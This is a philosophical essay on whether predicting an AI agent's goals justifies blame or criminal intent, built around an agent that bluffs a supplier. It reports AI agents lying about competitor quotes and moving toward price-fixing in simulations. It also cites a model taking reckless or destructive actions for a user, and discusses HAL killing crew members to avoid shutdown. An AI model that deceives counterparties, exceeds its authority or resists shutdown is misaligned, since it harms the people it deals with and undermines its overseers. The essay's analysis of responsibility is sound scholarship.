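# Attributing intent and responsibility to AI agents when goals are treated as predictive tools

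## What does it mean to attribute a goal, and what do blame and legal intent require?

An AI agent is a software system that carries out tasks for a person or company with little supervision, such as searching, writing messages, spending money and closing deals. Most current agents run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text how to produce more of it. People explain what these agents do much as they explain each other, by saying what the agent wanted and believed. Philosophers disagree about what such an explanation requires. Some hold that it only has to predict behaviour well. But blame and criminal law often depend on whether someone meant to do what they did, which seems to depend on what went on inside them. The question for philosophy of mind, ethics and law is whether a goal that serves only to predict behaviour can also support blame or a finding of criminal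 intent.

Suppose a firm tells an AI purchasing agent to buy accounting software as cheaply as it can. The supplier asks for $50,000. The agent replies that another vendor has offered a comparable package for $40,000, although no other vendor has made an offer, and the supplier comes down to $42,000. Nobody at the firm told the agent whether it could bluff, and nobody read the message before it went out. The firm is the principal, the party on whose behalf an agent acts. Did the agent lie? Did it intend to deceive the supplier? Who is at fault?

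Very similar behaviour has appeared in tests. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a simulated vending business in which Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 told a supplier that it had "a competing distributor quoting lower", which was a lie by Andon Labs' account. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes fabricated competitor quotes from another Anthropic model. No real supplier lost money in these simulations, but such statements would have consequences in real negotiations. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) points out that once a firm authorises an agent to bargain, the agent's offers and acceptances directly determine the contract terms. Automation also extends bargaining to suppliers that a firm could not afford to negotiate with one by one, and systematic errors spread across all those deals. A habit of bluffing would presumably spread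 the same way.

Whether the agent lied depends on how we define lying. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a study of language models that haggle with each other, counts giving self-serving false or misleading information as deception. In one of its examples, a seller that could accept $1.29 for its goods offers them at $1.95 and calls that a fair price. By this standard, the negotiating agent plainly deceived the supplier. The usual philosophical account of lying is more demanding, because it requires the speaker to believe that what she says is false and to intend her hearer to believe it. On that account, we can't say whether the agent lied until we say what it means for such a system to believe or intend anything.

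### Three ways to predict the agent

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three strategies for predicting what a system will do. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary of his chapter on the subject, describes them largely in his own words.

An observer who takes the *physical stance* predicts a system's behaviour from the laws of physics and the system's material make-up. For the negotiating agent, that means the electrical states of chips in a data centre. Such an observer could in principle predict every character of the message to the supplier, though nobody could do so in practice. Even then, the prediction would not identify anything as a bid or a price.

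The *design stance* leaves out physical detail and assumes that the system will work as its makers meant it to. The firm's engineers know that the model reads the correspondence and writes a reply, that another program emails the reply, and that a spending cap blocks any order above $50,000. From this they can predict that the agent will answer and that it will not overspend. The bluff is harder to predict because no engineer wrote a rule for it, but knowing how the model was trained still helps. *EvoEmo* (2025), which evolved emotional tactics for agents in price negotiations, traces their manipulation to a process that selects for payoff and puts little or no penalty on the method. Truthful bargaining can also do well, but pressure and mild deception were often easier for the process to discover.

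An observer who takes the *intentional stance* treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. The negotiating agent's purpose gives it one obvious goal, a low price. For beliefs, Dennett's rule of thumb is to attribute all the truths relevant to the system's interests that its experience has made available. The agent's correspondence contains no rival bid, and one would matter a great deal to a buyer seeking a discount, so the observer credits the agent with the belief that there is none. If the observer also credits it with believing that the supplier fears losing the sale and has no way to check for other bids, then a rational buyer in its position with no other concerns would bluff. *EvoEmo* applies the same reasoning to a seller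 agent that cares only about price, for which a white lie about another interested buyer is rational if it gets a better outcome.

This last prediction took a few lines to derive, and it applies to more than the one message. An observer can also expect the agent to be vague if the supplier asks for the rival's name, and to drop the subject once the contract is signed. But the observer can't predict the exact wording or the figure of $40,000 this way. Dennett never claimed that sort of precision for the intentional stance. He thought that in chess it usually rules out only about ninety per cent of an opponent's legal moves.

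An *intentional agent* is a system whose behaviour we can explain well by attributing beliefs and goals to it. The term doesn't imply that the system is conscious or understands right and wrong. The definition is so broad that Dennett included a thermostat, with its handful of beliefs about whether the room is too cold. On his account, richer systems differ from the thermostat in how specific the attributed beliefs can be. If the same thermostat were connected to a water tank, its "beliefs" could just as well be about water levels. When the negotiating agent deals with a supplier of office chairs, it writes about chairs, which makes it much harder to reinterpret its beliefs as being about something else.

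### Three readings of "it wanted the discount"

Everyone in the debate can use the intentional stance. They part company over what makes its results true, if anything does.

An instrumentalist about goals treats a statement such as "it wanted the discount" as a tool for prediction. The statement is justified if it predicts the agent's behaviour well, whether or not any inner state matches it. This position is attractive for AI because people can talk sensibly about what a network with billions of parameters will do without first settling what is going on inside it. The drawback is that if someone asks whether the agent *really* wanted the discount, an instrumentalist can only point to the record of successful predictions.

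A realist about goals holds that "it wanted the discount" is true only if some state of the system plays the role of that goal. Jerry Fodor, the philosopher most associated with this view of human minds, thought beliefs were something like sentences written in the brain. Stich, in *Connectionism, Realism, and realism*, states the general claim that the internal states that cause behaviour divide up roughly as everyday talk of beliefs and desires divides them. For the negotiating agent, something in the computation would have to represent a lower price and steer the choice of message. If investigators found only a stock phrase that the model had learned from thousands of sales emails, the sentence would be false, however many messages it had helped to predict.

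There is some evidence of the kind a realist wants. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals, and that analyses of its internals indicate that it is "aware that these actions are transgressive" at the time. Fable 5, the model with the imaginary distributor, has the same underlying weights. But the finding is about reckless and destructive actions, and may not apply to a bluff in a price negotiation. It is also a developer's interpretation of its own model, and "aware" is a strong word for a pattern of network activity.

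The third reading, the pattern reading, is Dennett's own and lies between these two. On this reading, "it wanted the discount" is true when it picks out an objective pattern in the agent's behaviour, whatever mechanism produces that pattern. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) compares beliefs to centres of gravity. There are facts about where an object's centre of gravity is, even though nobody could find it by cutting the object open.

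He also gives a test for when a pattern is real. Take a picture made of 900 black and white dots. Anyone can transmit it exactly by listing the dots, at a cost of 900 bits. If the picture consists of evenly spaced black bars with a few stray dots, there is a cheaper way: state the rule for the bars, then list the exceptions. The pattern is real if

length of the rule + length of the list of exceptions < length of the full listing,

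and it is real whether or not anyone has thought of the rule. As the stray dots multiply, the list of exceptions grows, until the rule saves nothing and there is no pattern left to talk about. For the negotiating agent the full listing would be a log of everything it wrote across, say, a thousand negotiations. If "it seeks the lowest price and will say what the supplier cannot check" plus a list of exceptions does the job in much less space, the goal is really there in the conduct. This is a claim about behaviour only. As *Grokking the Intentional Stance* brings out, Dennett kept it apart from the further claim that a similarly shaped pattern inside the head produces the outward one. A person can doubt the inner pattern without doubting the outer.

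It is wrong, or at least careless, to call Dennett an instrumentalist. He used the word for himself for a while, but Stich reports that he came to regard this as "a tactical error", since he had always been some kind of realist about beliefs and desires, though never as strong a realist as Fodor. Dennett later called his position "mild realism" and placed it in the middle of a range from Fodor to Paul Churchland, who denied that beliefs exist. According to *Really Real Patterns* (2022), it remains unclear how far Dennett's account commits him to realism. The paper proposes a stricter criterion, under which a short program must be able to compute the interpretation that maps the physical system onto the pattern. Without a limit on length, someone could use a long enough translation manual to attribute even a desire for discounts to the weather.

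The instrumentalist and pattern readings both treat successful prediction as enough to justify attributing a goal, which matters for blame. On the instrumentalist reading, that success shows only that the attribution is a useful tool, while on the pattern reading it shows a fact about how the agent behaves. Neither reading gives the supplier what a realist would call an intention behind the false bid.

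### Cause, answerability, blame and liability

"The agent was responsible for the price cut" can mean at least four things.

It can mean that the agent *caused* the price cut, since the supplier lowered the price because of the agent's message. Causing a loss doesn't require having a goal, as storms and software bugs cause losses too.

Responsibility can mean that someone is *answerable*, so others may properly demand an explanation from them and expect them to put things right. The firm's head of purchasing is answerable for the false bid even if she first hears of it from the supplier's lawyer.

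To be *blameworthy* is to be a fitting target of blame, which is different from being a useful one, since blaming someone who had no part in the matter sometimes gets good results. Many philosophers tie blameworthiness to desert, the idea that a wrongdoer merits blame or punishment for the act itself, whatever good the blame does. Others start from the emotions. R. Jay Wallace's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computing and Moral Responsibility* mentions, connects blame and resentment with the violation of expectations that people hold each other to. Intent matters a great deal to resentment. A supplier who loses $8,000 can complain even if the cause was an honest mix-up, but a deliberate lie also gives the supplier a reason to feel resentment.

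Finally, someone can be legally *liable*, meaning a court can make them pay or punish them. Liability often goes with blame but does not have to. Employers pay for wrongs their employees commit on the job, even wrongs the employer did nothing to encourage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1985 proposal by Snapper to make computers themselves liable in civil but not criminal law. Something like malpractice insurance would pay the court's awards, and rising premiums would push whoever pays them to improve the machines. This arrangement does not require a computer to have done anything blameworthy.

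The four can apply to different parties. In the software purchase, the agent is a cause, the head of purchasing is answerable, the firm may well be liable, and quite possibly nobody is blameworthy. Andreas Matthias named this last possibility in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because the maker or operator can know and control what it will do. Matthias argued that when machines learn, their makers and operators may be in principle unable to predict the behaviour, and it then seems unjust to hold them responsible for it. A responsibility gap is a harm for which no human seems blameworthy and the machine seems unfit for blame.

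The negotiating agent looks like an example, but a weaker one than it would have been in 2004. Matthias's argument depends on the behaviour being unpredictable, and a made-up rival bid is one of the first things anyone taking the intentional stance would expect from an agent told only to save money. Now that published tests have shown models doing exactly this, a firm cannot easily claim to be surprised. The better we can predict an agent's behaviour by attributing goals to it, the more of the fault we can assign to the people who could have made the prediction.

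*Compatibilism* is the view that free choice and responsibility can exist even if every event is determined by earlier causes. If this is right, determination alone excuses neither people nor machines, so the agent isn't excused just because it is a program whose message followed inevitably from its training and instructions. Dennett defended versions of the view for decades, and both his essay on the fictional computer HAL and Christian List's conditions for free will build on it. Compatibilism removes one objection to blaming the agent, but it doesn't show that the agent deserves blame, since thermostats are as determined as people and compatibilists don't blame them.

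### Four grades of legal fault

*Mens rea* is the mental element of a crime. The standard American scheme for it comes from the Model Penal Code, a model statute that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and that many US states have drawn on. The Code has four levels of culpability, applied here to one result, the supplier's false belief in a rival bid.

| Level | What the Code requires, in brief | A version of the invented bid |
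|---|---|---|
| Purpose | It is the actor's conscious object to cause the result. | The agent cites the bid so that the supplier will believe in it and cut the price. |
| Knowledge | The actor is aware that the result is practically certain. | The order form will not go out until its "competing quote" box contains a number. The agent makes one up to get the form sent, certain that the supplier will take it as genuine. |
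| Recklessness | The actor consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. | The agent finds a low price on an old web page, registers that the offer has probably lapsed, and presents it as a live bid without checking. |
| Negligence | The actor should be aware of such a risk and is not. | The agent mistakes the firm's own target price, which is in its notes, for a vendor's quote. |

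For recklessness and negligence, the lapse must also be a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave. Foreseeing a result as practically certain without aiming at it, as in the order-form version, is also called *oblique intent*.

The supplier could receive the same email in all four versions, but they differ in what the agent was trying to achieve and what it believed. These differences matter legally. For example, theft by deception under the Code requires purpose, so a buyer who honestly misread his notes has not committed it.

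Only purpose requires a goal of deceiving someone, while knowledge requires a belief about what will happen and recklessness a belief about what might. An observer who takes the intentional stance attributes beliefs and goals together, because the observer can't predict what an agent will do from its goal without also assuming what it believes. So if predictive success justifies attributing either, it justifies attributing both. Negligence differs because it consists in failing to notice something a reasonable person would have noticed, and it is far from obvious who the reasonable person is when the buyer is a language model.

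The Code's wording is also a problem because "conscious object" and "consciously disregards" seem to describe an inner life, which an intentional agent need not have. Still, AI agents sometimes show many of the outward signs of intent that lawyers look for. TechRepublic reports that in the vending simulations, Claude Opus 5 recognised at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, and later moved toward similar coordination anyway. A prosecutor who found that sequence in a human manager's emails would consider it strong evidence of intent.

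Causation does not require a goal, and some liability applies whatever the agent had in mind, so neither is at issue here. Suppose the only justification for saying "the agent wanted the discount and believed that no rival bid existed" is that this predicts its behaviour well. Which of the remaining notions can rest on that attribution: answerability, blameworthiness, liability that depends on intent, and, within criminal law, purpose, knowledge, recklessness or negligence?

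## Can predictive success make an AI agent responsible?

If engineers could trace every word of the false bid back through the network's arithmetic, the agent's wants might seem to add nothing to the explanation. The same worry arises about people, whose brains also run on physics and chemistry, and philosophers debated the human case long before machines could negotiate. Dennett's position in that debate is a good starting point because later attempts to credit AI agents with free choice build on it.

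### Does a mechanical explanation cancel a purposive one?

In *The Conceivability of Mechanism* (1968), Norman Malcolm imagined a man who climbs a ladder because the wind has blown his hat on to the roof. Malcolm concluded that if a complete science of the nervous system could give sufficient causes for every movement of the man's limbs, the man would have climbed in exactly the same way without any intention of getting his hat back, so the intention would explain nothing. Malcolm admitted that he hadn't proved this, and hoped to provoke a convincing defence of the opposite view.

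Dennett's *Mechanism and Responsibility* (1973) begins with cases that seem to favour Malcolm. In one, a man's leg swings out and kicks someone, and a doctor finds that an epileptic discharge fired the muscles. In another, a man never says the word "father". A psychoanalyst suspects buried hatred and a layman suspects a bet, until a surgeon finds a tiny lesion in the speech centre of the man's brain. In both cases, we stop explaining the man's behaviour by his reasons and stop holding him responsible for it.

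Dennett thought these examples mislead us because their mechanical explanations are so short. One lesion accounts for the silence, whatever the man knew or wanted. He used the wasp *Sphex* to show what changes when the explanation gets longer. The wasp drags a paralysed cricket to the edge of her burrow, goes in to inspect, and comes out to fetch it. If someone moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, she drags it back to the edge and inspects again. One wasp did this forty times. A designer could give the wasp a routine for moved crickets, then another for the next trick, and so on. There would always be one more trick, so any finite mechanism, including a person, is a bit like *Sphex*. But after enough improvements nobody would call the behaviour rigid, and its mechanical explanation might fill twenty volumes. That explanation would show that each response had to follow from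 its causes, but not that the response was unreasonable, just as knowing how a calculator is wired gives us no reason to doubt its answer that 18 times 6 is 108.

A large language model is clearly a twenty-volume case, so a mechanical account of the false bid doesn't by itself show that the agent had no reason for it. A short account might. If investigators found that the model mentions a competing quote whenever an email contains a dollar sign and the word "software", regardless of what else the email contains, the purposive explanation would fail as it did for the kick.

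Dennett's test for responsibility is whether an input has its effect as information or by short-circuit. If you creep up behind someone and yell "flinch, please!", he will flinch, but not because you asked. If the firm tells its agent that bluffing could drive the supplier away, and the agent stops bluffing, the warning worked through its content. If a meaningless string of characters in the supplier's email set off a bluff every time, it would be short-circuiting the agent, and we'd have much weaker grounds for saying the agent bluffed for a reason.

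Someone might object that all the agent's dispositions came from training, so they are no more its own than a belief implanted by a surgeon. Dennett discussed implanted beliefs using the example of Tom, who is brainwashed into believing that he has an older brother in Cleveland. In one version, Tom can't answer when someone asks the brother's name, so he thinks back over his childhood and gives up the belief. If he does something rash before checking, he is responsible, because we expect people to inspect their beliefs before doing anything important. In another version, Tom has a whole web of false memories, and his responsibility depends on whether a reasonable effort would have exposed them. In a third, he insists both that he is an only child and that he has a brother, and we excuse him as insane.

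The verdicts depend on Tom's ability to respond to evidence and argument, and the fact that someone else planted the belief doesn't settle any of them. By this standard, the agent's training doesn't excuse it. Training would be an excuse if it had left the agent unable to stop bluffing when given a good reason to.

Dennett insisted that the intentional stance has no moral dimension of its own. Dismantling a chess computer isn't monstrous, and a hunter can stalk a tiger by asking what he would do in its place without admitting the tiger to the moral community. Treating something as a person requires adding moral commitment to the intentional stance. Dennett called the result the *personal stance* and described adopting it as a choice that is "not provably right or wrong". On his 1973 view, a perfect record of predicting the negotiating agent would make it a candidate for blame, but couldn't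 prove that anyone should blame it.

### What a person needs beyond beliefs and goals

In *Conditions of Personhood* (1976), Dennett tried to say what else a morally accountable being needs. He discussed six conditions. A person is rational, has beliefs and desires, and is something others take a certain stance towards. A person can also take that stance in return, communicate in language, and be conscious of itself in a special way. Dennett treated the first three conditions as a set that every intentional system (his term for an intentional agent) meets, even an ivy that "seeks" the light around a corner. The other three are harder to meet, and each builds on the one before.

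Reciprocity requires *second-order* intentions, meaning beliefs and desires about beliefs and desires. Dennett thought that the best evidence for them was deception. A correspondent had told him about a dog that wanted her owner's chair. Whimpering didn't work, so she scratched at the front door, and when he got up to let her out she ran back and took the chair. It looks as though she wanted him to believe that she wanted to go out. But Dennett saw a simpler explanation, which requires no beliefs about his mind: she had learned that scratching brings him to the door. If she had done something new, like looking out of the window and growling, this simpler explanation would have failed.

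The false bid looks like the product of a second-order intention. Since nobody else had offered anything, the supplier had little reason to concede $8,000 except its belief that a rival had bid. But as with the dog, the agent might have learned only that mentioning a rival quote tends to bring prices down, without modelling anybody's beliefs. The test is again whether it does something new. If the agent named a vendor that this supplier had complained of losing customers to, and avoided vendors whose prices the supplier could look up, it would be fitting the lie to what the supplier knows, which a learned phrase can't easily explain.

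Language requires another layer. Dennett followed the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that someone who means something by her words intends her audience to recognise that intention. Hardly anyone consciously thinks this through before speaking, but Dennett thought such intentions could be present in the way behaviour is organised, without matching thoughts. Predictive success is at least the right kind of evidence for everything described so far.

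Blame, however, depends on self-consciousness. Dennett took from Elizabeth Anscombe the idea that people are responsible for an action only if they were aware of it under the relevant description. Otherwise they are in no special position to say why they did it, and nobody can argue them out of doing it again. From Harry Frankfurt he took the idea that persons have desires about which of their desires should move them, as a smoker may wish that she didn't want cigarettes. Frankfurt called creatures without such desires "wantons" and counted small children and all nonhuman animals among them. Dennett argued that to act on such a desire, someone has to reason with herself as she would with another person. He thought this was the only case where the relevant structure must show up in actual episodes of conscious thought.

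If the head of purchasing asks the negotiating agent why it cited a bid that didn't exist, the agent will probably say something sensible about leverage. But Anscombe's condition also requires the one who answers to be better placed than other people to know the reason. A model that has learned from millions of human explanations can suggest a likely motive for a message it reads in a log, but anyone else reading the log could do the same.

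It isn't obvious that Dennett can require conscious episodes for moral personhood. David Wilson, a critic, pointed out that to be consistent Dennett must attribute higher-order intentions on the same pragmatic grounds as ordinary ones, and that he explicitly does so. On those grounds, an agent would have desires about its desires whenever attributing them helped us predict its behavior. But the requirement of conscious episodes doesn't fit this approach, because a useful prediction isn't a conscious episode and may be poor evidence of one. As long as Dennett keeps the requirement, predictive success can't establish that an agent meets his conditions for moral personhood.

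Dennett also refused to say that the six conditions together are enough to make someone a person. He thought a person is an ideal that human beings only approximate, and that any threshold for counting as one would be arbitrary. He accepted the uncomfortable consequence that evidence that someone knowingly and freely did wrong is also evidence that he falls short of the ideal. Our confidence that we are dealing with a person therefore weakens just when we need to decide whether to blame him.

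### Deep Blue, HAL and the excuses

Twenty years later Dennett applied these ideas to two computers, one real and one fictional. *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, which he drafted in 1996 and published in 1997, starts from a dictionary definition of mens rea that covers purposes, beliefs and negligence. It doesn't require feelings, since a killer is no less guilty for having felt nothing. Dennett thought that purposes and beliefs of a drab, unemotional kind were already common in computer programs.

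Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, had skeletal beliefs and desires. In the first game of its 1996 match against Garry Kasparov, with its own king under fierce attack, it worked out that it had time to capture a stray pawn. Dennett credited the machine with the win because its designers hadn't found the winning moves. But he thought its beliefs and desires were "not quite" enough for mens rea. His objection was that Deep Blue's world is too limited for it to commit a misdeed, since it can't consider cheating, not that its beliefs and desires were fake. A human grandmaster might throw a game to save a life, and we might blame one who refused to, but Deep Blue has no way of knowing that a life is at stake.

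To act in the wider world, a system like Deep Blue would have to take in far more information and manage many projects at once. It would then have to monitor its own thinking, so Dennett concluded that it would need higher-order intentions, meaning beliefs about its beliefs and desires about its desires. He called these a necessary precondition for moral responsibility. Deep Blue avoids searching the same line of play twice, but only because its designers built that in as a fixed policy. It can't talk about its own play or criticise how it evaluates positions. A responsible agent also needs enough knowledge of human life for "a modicum of understanding or empathy". Dennett deliberately required only this much, because we hold many obtuse people responsible.

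The negotiating agent looks better qualified than Deep Blue on most of these points. It can mislead a supplier and discuss its own conduct, and it learned from text that describes human life in great detail. Its ability to correct itself is more doubtful. If asked to review its message, the agent may well call the message misleading. But a deployed model usually doesn't learn permanently from a conversation, so this criticism is lost when the conversation ends unless the agent or the firm saves it.

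HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, meets the higher-order condition by stipulation. It kills one astronaut and three hibernating crew members when the crew threaten to disconnect it. Dennett went through the defences a lawyer might raise for a human in HAL's position.

- **Insanity.** HAL may have internal states that work much as emotions do, setting priorities and shifting attention. If a blown fuse or the strain of the mission had thrown these out of balance, HAL would deserve a verdict of diminished responsibility.
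- **Brainwashing.** The novel says that HAL was trained for the mission. Training turns into brainwashing when the trainee can no longer think for itself, so that reasons and new evidence stop moving it. The only sign of this in HAL is that it makes a mistake, which Dennett considered weak evidence because any intelligent machine is fallible.
- **Excusable ignorance.** HAL may not have understood that the crew could reverse the disconnection, in which case some of the blame might belong to its trainers.
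- **Duress.** HAL could plead self-defence. It might also have believed that the mission would fail without it, which would put it in the same dilemma as a devoted human officer.

Dennett never reached a verdict on HAL. Insanity and brainwashing excuse an agent because it can no longer respond to reasons, while duress excuses an agent that can respond to reasons but has an overwhelming reason to act as it did. Duress doesn't excuse the negotiating agent, which stood to lose only a discount. Ignorance is a more promising defence, because nobody had told the agent whether it could bluff. But that defence weakens if the best explanation of the message is that the agent expected the supplier to take the bid as real. The defence also shifts some of the blame to the firm, much as Dennett shifted some of HAL's blame to its trainers.

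### List's three conditions

Dennett left it rather open how to check whether a given system qualifies. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, gives a more definite checklist, though only for free will. He argues that judges use the term in a down-to-earth sense. When a judge treats a premeditated crime differently from harm caused by a sleepwalker, she isn't asking whether the defendant could break the laws of nature. She wants to know whether the defendant chose the act and controlled it. A system has free will in this sense if and only if it meets three conditions:

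1. *Intentional agency*: it can act towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
2. *Alternative possibilities*: it sometimes has more than one course of action open to it.
3. *Causal control*: its beliefs, desires and intentions are the difference-making causes of what it does.

For each condition, List asks whether we have good explanatory reasons to think that the system meets it.

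In his account of intentional agency, List defines beliefs as representations of what things are like, and desires as representations of a state to bring about or as rankings of such states. The obvious objection to attributing these to a language model is that it gives inconsistent answers to different people and may only be reproducing statistical patterns in text. List replies with an argument from Levinstein and Herrmann that representing the world accurately could help a system predict text, so training it to predict text might produce belief-like states as a by-product. Whether this has happened is largely an empirical question. List also cites work by Gurnee and Tegmark, who found individual units in language models that encode where places are and when events happened. This is decent evidence of something like beliefs about geography and dates, but List offers much less evidence that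 the models have goals.

According to List, an intentional explanation of an agent's conduct assumes that the agent had alternative possibilities, evaluated them in light of its goals, and chose one on that basis. To explain the false bid, we say that the agent could have asked openly for a discount or paid the full $50,000, but that bluffing looked to it like the best way to get a low price.

### How a deterministic machine can have options

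List argues that a computer could have done something else even if its physical state fixes what it does next, because what is possible depends on what we hold fixed. We can hold fixed the *micro-state*, down to the last binary operation, or only the *macro-state*, which describes the system in terms of its beliefs and goals. Many micro-states can realise the same macro-state.

A toy version of the negotiating agent has four micro-states, m1 to m4. In macro-state A, the agent wants a low price, believes there is no rival bid, and has no instructions about bluffing. Macro-state B is the same except that the firm has forbidden bluffs.

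| Macro-state | Micro-state | Next message |
|---|---|---|
| A: no instruction about bluffing | m1 | cites a false bid |
| A: no instruction about bluffing | m2 | asks openly for a discount |
| B: the firm forbids bluffs | m3 | asks openly for a discount |
| B: the firm forbids bluffs | m4 | asks openly for a discount |

Let f be the rule that takes each micro-state to the next message. Given any one micro-state, f delivers exactly one message, so at that level the machine is deterministic. Given only a macro-state M, the possible messages are all those that some micro-state in M would produce:

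f(M) = { f(m) : m is in M }.

So f(A) contains two messages and f(B) contains one. In A, the agent could bluff or ask openly, even if the system is fully deterministic at the level of micro-states. These two options follow from a true description of the system at the level of beliefs and goals, not from ignorance. Grouping micro-states together doesn't automatically produce alternatives, as B shows, but the agent can still be free, since List only requires that it *sometimes* have them.

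A lot depends on how much the macro-state includes. List discusses Martin Luther, who reportedly said he could do no other than stand by his criticism of the Church. Dennett had used Luther to argue that a free choice doesn't need alternatives. List thinks Luther could have recanted but wasn't prepared to give up his values. But if Luther's macro-state includes all his values and how strongly he holds them, perhaps every micro-state that realises it leads to the same answer, as in B. List therefore needs a macro-state that doesn't settle the decision. He has good reason to want one, since he also holds that a free agent can be perfectly predictable. He always orders a non-alcoholic drink in restaurants, and his friends know he will, but he says the choice is still his.

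Another worry is luck. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, weighted by probability, so the difference between m1 and m2 might just be a random number. The agent could then really have gone either way, but its goals wouldn't explain why it went one way rather than the other. Critics of free will have long made a similar complaint about human choices.

### Which cause makes the difference?

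List's condition of causal control is meant to distinguish genuine actions from things that merely happen in a system. A mental state is a difference-making cause of an action if two counterfactuals hold:

1. If the agent did not have that state, it would not perform the action.
2. If the agent had that state in other similar circumstances, it would also perform the action.

The agent's intention to make the supplier believe in a rival bid made the difference if two conditions hold. First, the agent would not have cited a rival bid without that intention. Second, with the same intention, it would still have cited one if the asking price had been $48,000 or the supplier had written in French. The exact pattern of electrical charges in the chips was sufficient for the message, but it did not make the difference, because the agent would presumably have sent the same message if a few of those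 charges had been different.

List also puts this in terms of *control variables*, things you can change to systematically change what interests you. We usually influence people by giving them information and motives rather than by acting directly on their neurons. Likewise, a firm that wants its agent to stop bluffing would do better to change what the agent has been told than to adjust numbers in the network one at a time. This ties the message to the intention, but it doesn't fully answer the worry about luck, because it leaves open why the agent formed that intention rather than another.

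List treats explanatory success as an indicator of real agency and control, not as what they consist in. His argument is therefore not committed to instrumentalism, though it may look that way because every condition depends on what explains behaviour well. He compares explanatory success to a driving licence, which is good evidence that someone can drive but isn't the ability itself. Similarly, we believe in gravity because assuming it explains so much. A realist about goals can therefore accept List's method. On this reading, predictive success is fallible evidence that an agent is free, but it doesn't make the agent free, let alone responsible.

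### Agents that run on language models

Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychology researcher at Aalto University, applied the three conditions to language-model agents in 2025. His abstract, which Neuroscience News reprints in *Does AI Have Free Will?*, concerns systems that combine a language model with memory, planning and execution units, which let them set their own goals, break those goals into plans and adjust to feedback. His two examples are Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, and Spitenik, a fictitious assassin drone. Martela argues that postulating goals, alternatives and effective intentions is the best and "only viable" way to explain either of them.

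He concludes that both have *functional free will*, meaning that an observer has to assume they have free will to understand and predict their behaviour. He doesn't claim that they are conscious or that they have what he calls physical free will, in which intentions alter physical chains of cause and effect. But he means the functional claim strongly, telling ZME Science in *Does AI have free will?* that if something meets all three conditions, "we can't but conclude that it has free will".

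Voyager is the better example because it keeps explicit goals and plans, so an observer who says that it is pursuing a plan can often check what the plan was. Spitenik can illustrate the conditions, but nobody can test whether an intentional explanation of a fictional drone is better than its rivals. The phrase "only viable" seems too strong even for Voyager, whose designers can explain some of what it does from how they built it. Even if the phrase were accurate today, a better explanation might later make it inaccurate.

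### Would better interpretability take the agent's freedom away?

That possibility is also a problem for List because of how he treats chess computers. A chess program evaluates every legal move and picks the one that scores best, which sounds like an agent choosing between options. List doesn't want to say that it has free will, because we can describe it just as well as a rule that takes each board position to the next, without mentioning choice. He thinks we should attribute free will to a system only when viewing it as a choice-making agent explains it better than a description without choice. For people it often does, and List says the same would hold for an AI system so complex that non-intentional explanations were "practically infeasible".

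Whether it is infeasible to predict an agent's behavior without mentioning goals depends on who is predicting. If researchers learned to read language models so well that they could predict every message from a compact account of the network's circuits, the negotiating agent would be in the same position as the chess computer. It would have lost its free will even though nothing about it had changed. Free will in this sense isn't worth much as a moral status, because a firm could preserve it by keeping the agent's workings obscure, and might then try to shift some of the blame on to the agent.

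Whether we need the intentional stance to explain Deep Blue can depend on who is explaining. Dennett called the stance the only good strategy against a strong chess computer, which is surely right for someone playing against one. List considers what someone could explain with a complete description of the program, and finds it dispensable.

List's best reply comes from his own account of control variables. Researchers who understood the circuits would know which low-level states produced the false bid, but the agent's conduct might not vary systematically with those states. Suppose the researchers can stop the bluffing, in any negotiation, by changing the agent's representation of whether the supplier can check its story, while similar changes to individual numbers have no orderly effect. The variable that best controls the agent's behaviour would then be something like a belief, and it would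 have been there before anyone found it. Better interpretability would have confirmed the agent's control. If the researchers instead found that the message was a stock phrase produced by reflex, the agent never controlled it, however well people had predicted it by talking about what the agent wanted. In both cases, the research would change only our evidence about the agent's freedom.

Only someone who treats explanation as a sign of something further can give this reply. A strict instrumentalist can't say that the control was there all along, because she thinks an agent has control only insofar as attributing it is useful, and that usefulness changes with the tools people have. If the agent's freedom shouldn't depend on the state of interpretability research, it needs a firmer basis, such as realism or the pattern reading, which holds that a pattern is real whether or not anyone has noticed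 it.

The reply also means that we can no longer exclude the chess computer. If you double the value assigned to bishops in the program, it will play differently in thousands of positions, and changing any single transistor would not give you comparable control. List partly concedes this in a footnote, noting that a description still relying on the program's objective function may not have eliminated choice. It seems better to grant the chess computer a small degree of free will than to make free will depend on feasibility. Dennett similarly preferred to call trees negligible intentional systems rather than draw a sharp line. Another option is to compare the agent explanation with the mechanical one using a fixed formal standard, as Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg have proposed.

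### Free will without moral cognition

List says that free will is necessary for moral responsibility but not sufficient, so a chess computer could have a trace of free will without being open to blame. He treats free will as a descriptive and explanatory notion, and attributes it to the AI system as a whole rather than to the computer that runs it. Free will in this sense doesn't require consciousness, and many animals may have it. Moral responsibility is a normative matter and requires a richer kind of agency, which includes the capacity for moral cognition. Animals arguably lack that capacity, so a fox can choose to raid a henhouse without being to blame for it. List says only that AI systems with free will may eventually become candidates for moral responsibility.

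Martela agrees that free will isn't sufficient, though he calls it "one step closer to AI having moral responsibility for its actions". The article in Neuroscience News goes further than the remarks it quotes from him, suggesting that moral responsibility may move from the developer to the AI agent. Martela's three conditions don't establish that. An agent that meets one necessary condition for responsibility may still fail others. Even if an agent were blameworthy, that wouldn't automatically clear the people who built or deployed it, just as a salesman's guilt doesn't clear a manager who sent him out knowing he was a liar.

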